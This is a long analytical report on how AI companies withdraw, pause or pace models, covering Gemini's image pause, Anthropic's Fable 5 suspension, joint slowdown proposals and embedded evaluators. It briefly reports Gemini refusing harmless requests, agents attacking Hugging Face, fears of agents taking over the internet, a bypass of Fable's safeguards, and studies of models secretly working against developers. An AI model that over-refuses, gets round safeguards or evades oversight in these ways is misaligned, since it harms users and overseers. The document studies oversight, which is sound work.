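In early February 2024, Google began letting users of its Gemini app create pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate results, including America's Founding Fathers with a range of skin tones. Google apologised on 21 February and said it was working on an immediate fix. The next day it switched the feature off, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024).

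Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the feature to show a variety of people but had not excluded requests where variety made no sense. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that "we" had decided on the pause, but did not say who made the decision.

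Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, said on 26 February that he hoped to have the feature back within weeks, according to The Star's *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). It took about six months, so he badly underestimated how long it would take to repair even a fairly simple feature. Google's *New in Gemini* announced the feature's return in late August, starting with paying subscribers who used it in English. The restored feature would not create realistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children.

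Alphabet's shares fell 4.5% on 26 February, cutting its market value by about $90 billion, according to Greek Reporter (2024). Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reported a fall of 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, from the day of the pause, while the S&P 500 lost 0.3%.

The pause itself probably caused little of this fall. The steepest drop came two trading days later, when people were also mocking Gemini's written answers, such as its failure to say whether Musk or Hitler had done more harm. Pichai told staff that the offensive responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures, according to Michigan Public (2024). Investors seem to have reacted to what the fault suggested about Google's AI. But an executive who remembers that week might hesitate to admit a fault publicly.

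### Why most of these withdrawals held

Google could leave the image feature off for half a year because few customers depended on it. The rest of Gemini kept working, and Search, which earns far more, was a separate product. In April 2025 OpenAI had the previous version of GPT-4o ready to restore, and by 2026 nearly all users had moved to newer models. xAI also gave up little when it restricted Grok's image editing, because the rest of the chatbot kept running.

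The faults were also easy to see. Users posted the flattery and the strange pictures, so nobody inside OpenAI or Google could plausibly deny the problem. By contrast, a model's ability to help with a biological weapon might be visible only to a few specialists, who could not safely publish their evidence.

OpenAI reversed only the August 2025 removal, which had upset many paying customers at once. This is weak evidence about safety decisions, since OpenAI's leaders might have refused to restore GPT-4o if they had thought it was dangerous. But it suggests that customers would object quickly if a company withdrew a model they relied on.

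### Anthropic's 18 days without Fable 5

In June 2026, a warning from Amazon led to a government order that made Anthropic disable Claude Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells its models, so it had a good deal to lose from the halt it helped bring about. It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative, because one source told Politico that the government had asked for its opinion.

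Accounts of the next day differ. White House adviser David Sacks claimed that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*). Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (The Hacker News, 2026). A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes' notice and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security.

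Amodei argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that finding such a bypass should not lead to the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that the same standard would require every developer to stop releasing new models.

Anthropic's later tests supported Amodei. Amazon had obtained working attack code for one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If Sacks's account is right, Amodei refused to withdraw a model he believed was safe, which does not show that he would keep selling one he believed was dangerous. However, he was judging a product his company had just launched. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that the launch came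 about a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July.

Even this halt put little of Anthropic's revenue at risk. Annualised revenue had passed $47 billion in May, before Fable went on sale, and subscribers could use it at no extra cost until 22 June. Older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

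Customers protested even though they had hardly had time to build anything around the model. Two days after the order, more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives, some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift it. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable. If Anthropic had stopped the model on its own, these customers would have complained to Anthropic, which could have ended the halt at any moment.

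### Customers who cannot easily switch

A business that has built a model into its work cannot always replace it quickly. It may have written its instructions for that model, connected it to internal systems and tested it on its own cases, and another model may fail in different places. When OpenAI retires a model, business customers whose work depends on it can keep it for a limited time, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. That is sensible for an outdated model, but a company could not offer months of further use of a model it had found to be dangerous.

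Contracts also make withdrawal harder, because suppliers of business software commonly promise that a service will be available for a certain share of each month. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of interruption in 30 days, and an 18-day halt would reduce availability to 40%. But the supplier usually owes only a partial refund, and many contracts let it suspend a service for security reasons. A voluntary stop could still lead to more disputes with customers than one ordered by a government, because the supplier's own judgement may be disputed and is a less clear excuse than an order.

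Stopping abruptly can also hurt people. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction could slow the repair of software flaws. If hospitals or banks relied on a model, its developer would have to weigh the danger of leaving it running against that of switching it off. An executive who opposed the stop would have a serious public safety argument as well as a commercial one.

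Much therefore depends on whether the developer has a safe substitute. When Fable's safeguards block a request, Anthropic now passes it to Opus 4.8. This lets the company withdraw a dangerous ability while customers keep the rest of the model. The approach works if a classifier can recognise the dangerous requests. It would not help much if the model were deceiving its users or sabotaging their work, because any request could then be dangerous.

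An older model may also have the same fault. Anthropic cited the fact that eight other models could reproduce Amazon's result as evidence that it was harmless. If the result had been dangerous, the same fact would have meant that moving customers to Opus 4.8 solved nothing, and Anthropic would have had to withdraw several models at once.

The immediate cost of withdrawing one main model might be bearable. Suppose Anthropic's leading model brought in half of the company's roughly $180 million in daily revenue, and half of that model's work moved to Anthropic's older models. The company would lose about $45 million a day, or roughly $800 million in 18 days and $4 billion in three months, which it could easily cover from its reserves. But customers who rebuilt their systems around a competitor's model during those three months would have little reason to rebuild them again when Anthropic's model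 returned.

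## The September 2026 calls to slow down together

A company that stops alone may lose customers and its technical lead to competitors. If all the companies stopped together, none would fall behind. In September 2026, days after a researcher's resignation drew worldwide attention, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of development.

### Warnings from staff

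Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the commercial pressure, though he did not call it fake. He believed that researchers who saw the dangers kept going because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies making this decision alone.

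Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

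Others had left earlier in the year. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned on 9 February. In the part of his letter quoted in NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026), he warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, though many commentators suspected a dispute over safety. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies signed a joint call for action, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

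None of these people had the leverage of OpenAI's staff in 2023, who threatened to move to Microsoft together. Coxon left the industry, and Anthropic could replace him. His influence came from publicity. His post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios reported on it.

### What the leaders promised and what they only endorsed

Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet.

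Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so even his full plan would not be the kind of stop Anthropic promised in 2023.

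*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other leaders replied within nine hours. Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right." He had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a pause but had not joined the industry's earlier joint calls for a slowdown. Hassabis, now chairman of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but "the details need working through". Neither man committed his company to anything in his reply.

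Altman went further. He agreed that companies needed to pace development, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would bring them in too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying the listing could be a sacrifice, but OpenAI was growing slowly and losing money, so it may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

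Two companies promised to let outsiders watch them, but none promised to train or release models more slowly. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, the statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and that the industry should not police itself. A leading company that proposes a slowdown may well want to protect its lead, but Sacks's challenge was a fair test because such a company also has the most to give up by slowing down.

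### The argument that no company can stop alone

In February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that if one company stops, the others carry on, so the danger barely shrinks and the careful company loses influence. The others may also hire its researchers and win its customers.

A joint slowdown would avoid this problem, but its requirements depend on what the leaders want. If each would slow down as long as the others did, they mainly need a way to check on one another. If some would prefer to keep going while the others slowed, an agreement would also need penalties.

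Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, can be used to estimate how far a rival could advance while one company pauses alone. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. A rival that keeps this pace multiplies its models' time horizon by 2^(*t*/3.6) over a pause of *t* months.

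Suppose two companies both have models that can do 27-hour tasks, roughly the best that METR found among public models on its newer, harder tasks. Only one company then pauses.

| Length of pause | Rival's gain | Rival's time horizon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 29 hours |
| Six weeks | 30% | 35 hours |
| Two months | 47% | 40 hours |
| 3.6 months | 100% | 54 hours |
| One year | about 900% | about 270 hours |

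The example assumes that the rival improves at the average pace of the whole field, that this pace stays constant, and that the rival gains nothing extra from the pause, such as staff from the paused company. It also assumes that the paused company makes no progress, which probably overstates how far it would fall behind. While OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026, its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). They could use what they learned once the run restarted.

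The assumption of a constant pace may instead understate a rival's gain. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If time horizons doubled every 1.8 months instead, a rival's time horizon would grow by 19% in two weeks and more than double in two months.

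These percentages also make a short pause look worse than it is. If both companies later improve at the same speed, the one that paused for two weeks stays two weeks behind, and customers may not notice a gap that small. A year's pause would matter much more, because the rival's models could by then handle tasks ten times as long. The case against stopping alone is therefore weak for the short stops companies have actually made, though it is strong for long ones.

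### Where the argument fails

A company that stops removes the danger it was creating, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI could have prevented its models' attack on Hugging Face by pausing its training, but Anthropic could not have prevented it by pausing its own. Suppose four companies each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a disaster by accident. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 7.8%. If one company stops and the other three continue, that chance falls to about 5.9%.

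The argument works better for misuse. If a rival already sells a model that helps people build weapons, a criminal who cannot use one company's model can use the rival's. But each company would need to check that this is true of the particular model it is considering, not just that it has competitors.

A company that is two months ahead of its rivals can also pause for two months and at worst end up level with them. Amodei applies this reasoning to countries. He writes that American companies can slow down by as much as their lead over China, but that Chinese projects would pull ahead if the American companies slowed by more. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could pause for as long as its lead over OpenAI and Google. Its leaders might not know how large that lead is, but they could choose a pause well short of their best estimate.

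A company could also use the claim that others would do it anyway to defend any level of risk. The claim applies equally to a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and one with a 50% chance, since a rival might release something similar in either case. If all the companies reason this way, each is right that the others would go ahead, but only because they all act on the same excuse.

Rivals also don't move at a fixed speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If a leading company speeds up its competitors, stopping should slow them at least a little. After 12 September, it was also harder for any of these companies to assume that the others would keep racing if it stopped, because their leaders had just publicly called for a slower pace.

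### Would the absence of a careful company make things worse?

Amodei replies that a careful company can make the whole industry less dangerous by taking part in it. Other companies can copy its safety methods, and its example attracts employees who care about safety. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He writes that other companies then almost always become much more interested in that practice. A careful company has more of this influence when it is among the leaders, so if it fell behind, it might leave the industry to less careful companies.

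The reply has some force, since OpenAI and Google have copied several of Anthropic's practices, most recently its restricted release of Mythos. But it mainly supports the company's continued existence, and a company that pauses training for two months keeps its staff, products and published research. It might also set a useful example by showing competitors that a company can survive a pause. The reply also depends on Anthropic being more careful than the others, and its leaders are poor judges of that. Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, thought both were irresponsible.

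Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they cannot. He does not make this depend on whether competitors stop too, so he evidently does not think that a competitor continuing would always justify Anthropic doing the same. But he leaves Anthropic's leaders to decide when to stop, and stopping would go against their own commercial interest.

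### A rule that lets a rival's recklessness lower the standard

OpenAI wrote a form of the argument into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another company releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to weaken its own requirements for that kind of danger. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

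These conditions make the clause better than a general excuse, because OpenAI has to name the circumstances and outsiders can then dispute them. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and being safer than the least careful company is an easy standard to meet. As with the similar allowance in Google's framework, one reckless release could lower the standard across the industry.

The clause also fits poorly with what OpenAI's leaders say now. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have both said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

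### Competition law

An agreement to slow down could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agreed to delay better products, a court might treat them much like a cartel that agrees to produce less. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem.

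Courts are usually more lenient when companies agree on technical standards. An agreement on how to test models for dangerous abilities would be legally safer than an agreement on when anybody may train a better model. This probably explains why Amodei and Altman emphasised different things. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support, while Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

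The law does not prevent a company from stopping alone or announcing a limit that others then choose to copy. It becomes a serious obstacle when companies want to bargain over the limit or be assured that everyone will keep to it. Congress could remove much of the problem with a narrow exemption.

### Proposed limits on capability

On 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure on which companies could base such limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for its own models, and this figure had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest ones. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra,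 Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that it had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

Pachocki proposed that companies promise not to train models past a limit set by a score and other measurements until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He acknowledged that the scores OpenAI published give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The scores could also help a leading company work out how much it can slow down without losing its lead.

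Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies could loosen these limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading company should be willing to say the same. But Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

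Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offers to work with OpenAI on shared measures but doubts that perplexity would work well as a limit, because companies could game it and it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example of the second problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same score after pretraining, the first stage of training, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o only 127. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

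Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easily a company could cheat on such a limit. A model that never produces the letter Z has an infinitely bad perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. A company that then broke the agreement could use all these discoveries at once and quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit.

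They still think the limit would help, as long as a reasonable outside body judged compliance. The time gained could be worthwhile even if progress later sped up. The possibility of catching up also weakens the argument against stopping alone, because a company that kept its researchers working during a pause would recover part of what it lost.

No joint slowdown had taken effect by early December 2026. The companies had not agreed on a first limit, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models in November. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expected its figures on AI-led research and the use of its computers to change if companies coordinated. Outsiders may therefore be able to see when a slowdown begins.

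Amodei's first step has progressed furthest, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought in outside evaluators. But the companies still keep some control over what the public learns. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

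## Proposals to make a corporate stop last

With no joint slowdown in force, most current proposals would have individual companies change their own rules or contracts. Some would give leaders better evidence of danger, and others would make a stop harder to reverse.

### Named decisions and a supervisor who can order a stop

OpenAI has not said who ordered its stops in 2026, and Google does not name the people who approve its releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to start a record of every consequential decision before they act on it. The record would list who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still undo it. A public summary would name the decision-maker and include any warning that person overrode.

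Naming the person responsible for a decision may change little on its own. Meta's employees already knew that the refusal of parental controls for chatbots was a "Mark decision". People who expect blame may also choose whatever is easiest to defend, just as surgeons can keep their death rates low by refusing very sick patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that reviewers judge how someone made a decision rather than its outcome, though they admit that this only reduces the problem.

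They also propose putting a supervisor inside each company, with a contractual right to stop actions such as starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents work outside a sealed test environment. The participating companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors. Supervisors would take concerns to a named senior person, then to the board and finally to a new independent body, with a time limit at each step.

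Anthropic's board could withdraw the company's old promise to pause without anyone else's consent. A contract would fix that one defect. But a company could still leave the contract, restructure or move the work abroad, and it would be most tempted to do so when a stop threatened years of work. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede this, and they want investors, insurers and cloud providers to insist on supervision until governments require it by law.

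Banking offers some support for starting with a contract. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house examined its member banks and could suspend or expel them. However, regulators may not use the powers they have. Switzerland's regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had been worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

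Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI company that had described who outside the company could stop anything. They also ask each company to use its stop procedure or test it in front of independent observers, or admit that it has done neither. OpenAI comes closest because its safety committee has formally delayed work twice, but that committee belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit. A company could rehearse a stop at little cost by switching off an internal model for a weekend. It would find out who has the authority to do this, which work depends on the model and who tries to get it turned back on.

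### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, so that they could tell directors and the public about dangers that executives had missed or left out. Apollo was preparing to do this work itself.

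Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can make them remove information in categories set beforehand, but it decides what falls into them. Anthropic justifies the secrecy in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) by saying that some of the evidence would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive.

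These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic block the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, even though the reviewers called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR then had much fuller access and disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". A board deciding whether to stop a model needs to hear about such disagreements. Although METR could publish its view, it had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

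OpenAI's agreements with four assessors are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that give each assessor access to what its own assessment needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

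Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The rule helps keep gossip out of public reports, but it would also have excluded an account like Mira Murati's in 2023 without OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

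| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Same as an employee |
| Publication | No company veto, but redactions in set categories | Two reports, with possible redactions | Every override of a stop, with a name and reason |
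| Power to halt | None | None | Listed kinds of training, release and use of agents |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. To study how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

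METR has contradicted Anthropic in print, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But it has not yet had to choose between keeping its access and publishing a finding that could halt a major release.

Other evaluators depend on the company for money. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and admits that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake has a reason to stay on good terms with its client. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding and independence.

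### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

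The accord includes companies that had shown little interest in outside scrutiny. If Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, keep their word, they will have to let outsiders examine their work. But Meta and xAI already had safety staff when their chatbots caused scandals, and the people in charge overruled or ignored those staff. A new internal team will have the same problem unless it can block a release or take its objection to someone who can.

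The companies also have to hire auditors before anyone has set the standards. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but the tests may miss the danger. This is a good reason for auditors to publish their evidence so that other researchers can improve the methods, but a weaker reason to delay hiring auditors.

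A company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks bad publicity and the government's displeasure, which matter most to companies that want government contracts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a stronger incentive. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse of their models.

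A certifier could then threaten a company with financial loss. But companies might look for the most lenient certifier, a danger Ball recognises and tries to prevent. The protection would also remove one commercial reason for withholding a model that criminals could misuse. It would not cover an accident like the Hugging Face attack, because no customer caused it.

### Triggers and plans for pulling a model back

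Leaders who wait until a crisis to decide whether to stop a system face all the commercial pressure at once. They can avoid some of it by deciding beforehand what evidence will require them to stop. Safety frameworks are supposed to set these triggers. Stock exchanges use similar ones, halting trading when prices fall by a preset amount.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the Canadian company Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. On governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between these two governance scores was the largest in the four areas they examined, so companies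 could improve a good deal by adopting practices their peers already use.

In most of the frameworks, phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" weakened the commitments to major steps such as pausing development. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores measure what companies wrote, not how they behaved, and Anthropic was scored before it withdrew its promise to pause.

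A written trigger can still work, as it did when OpenAI paused some of its work with Astra in August 2026. But Anthropic gave up its triggers when its tests became hard to interpret. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a rule still requires judgement, because somebody has to define the trigger and decide whether a model has met it. They want the supervisor to make the second decision. They also suggest that companies publish how long each model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it, and state in advance which checks must be complete before the next step. A long review can still be poor, but a growing gap between the two times would show that checks were falling behind.

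Triggers mostly concern models that are not yet on sale. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams addressed models already on sale, borrowing from how computer security teams respond to attacks. They described responses ranging from limiting particular users or features to shutting a model down. They advised developers to keep control over access to their models, set up teams with response plans, and agree with customers in advance that the developer may take these steps.

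Companies have since adopted parts of this kind of plan. OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in about a day, and when Fable blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model. Such a plan makes a withdrawal quicker and less disruptive, but it doesn't make leaders want to withdraw a system.

A company needs a similar plan for its own use of its models. Stix and colleagues propose a team that monitors internal use, a separate board that supervises decisions about that use, and emergency procedures agreed with governments. The board would matter most where a safety committee's authority seems to cover only releases. But if executives appointed its members, the board would be little more independent than Google's existing councils.

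### Staff, shares and contracts

Employees often see a danger first and have the most to lose by reporting it. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker can pull a cord to stop production, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same protection for people who object to a release. They would show objectors' names only to the supervisor. OpenAI has a similar rule on pausing suspicious activity. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. But in a small team, colleagues can easily guess who objected, and an employee who keeps their job may still lose influence or a promotion.

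Pay is harder to change. A company could fix the dates of share sales long in advance, so that sales went ahead whether or not it released a model or dismissed its chief executive. It could also pay safety staff more in cash and stop rewarding managers for launching on time. No leading company seems to have announced a plan for this purpose. Such a plan would help with a short stop, but most of an employee's shares would still lose value if a long stop ended the company's growth.

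Customer contracts could let the supplier withdraw a model without notice for safety reasons, and require it to give refunds and offer an older model if that one is safe. These terms would settle many disputes in advance, but customers could still move to a competitor. Warnings to investors have a poor record, since OpenAI's did not stop some of its investors from fighting to bring Altman back.

Besides suspending a partner's licence to a halted model, a contract could bar the partner from hiring the developer's staff as a group during a dispute. American competition law tightly restricts agreements between companies not to hire each other's workers, though a narrow clause within a genuine partnership might be lawful. The clause would also weaken employees' ability to protest against bad directors.

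Directors could also employ their own staff and lawyers, which OpenAI's safety committee apparently still lacks. The staff and lawyers could interview witnesses and read test results without going through the chief executive. A frontier company could easily afford this, but the chief executive may take it as a sign of distrust, especially if he or she sits on the board.

### What would have changed November 2023

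A named decision-maker would not have helped OpenAI's directors, since everyone knew which four people had dismissed Altman. Capability triggers would not have helped either, because no dangerous model or test result prompted the dismissal. Legal protection might have made Murati more willing to repeat her complaints to the staff, but she was mainly worried about the company collapsing. A guaranteed share sale would have removed one reason for employees to sign the letter, but it would have covered only a small part of their holdings.

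Embedded evaluators could have found out whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its safety review, which Sutskever had not checked. A supervisor with the power to halt work could then have held the model back until the review was complete, and the directors might not have needed to dismiss anyone. Neither the evaluators nor the supervisor could have made a dismissal last, because evaluators have no say over who runs the company and the proposed supervisor could halt only particular kinds of work. A supervisor at OpenAI also could not have prevented Microsoft from testing GPT-4 in India on its own computers.

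Independent lawyers would probably have helped more with the dismissal itself. A quiet inquiry might have won Murati's public support, or shown the directors that their evidence was too weak to dismiss Altman yet. The kind of auditor the White House accord requires might have found any missed safety reviews, but only if the audit covered them in time.

A clause barring Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's staff as a group would have made the largest difference once the revolt began, because it would have removed the offer that let employees threaten to leave together. But OpenAI would have had to ask for the clause before Microsoft's 2023 investment, when OpenAI had little leverage.
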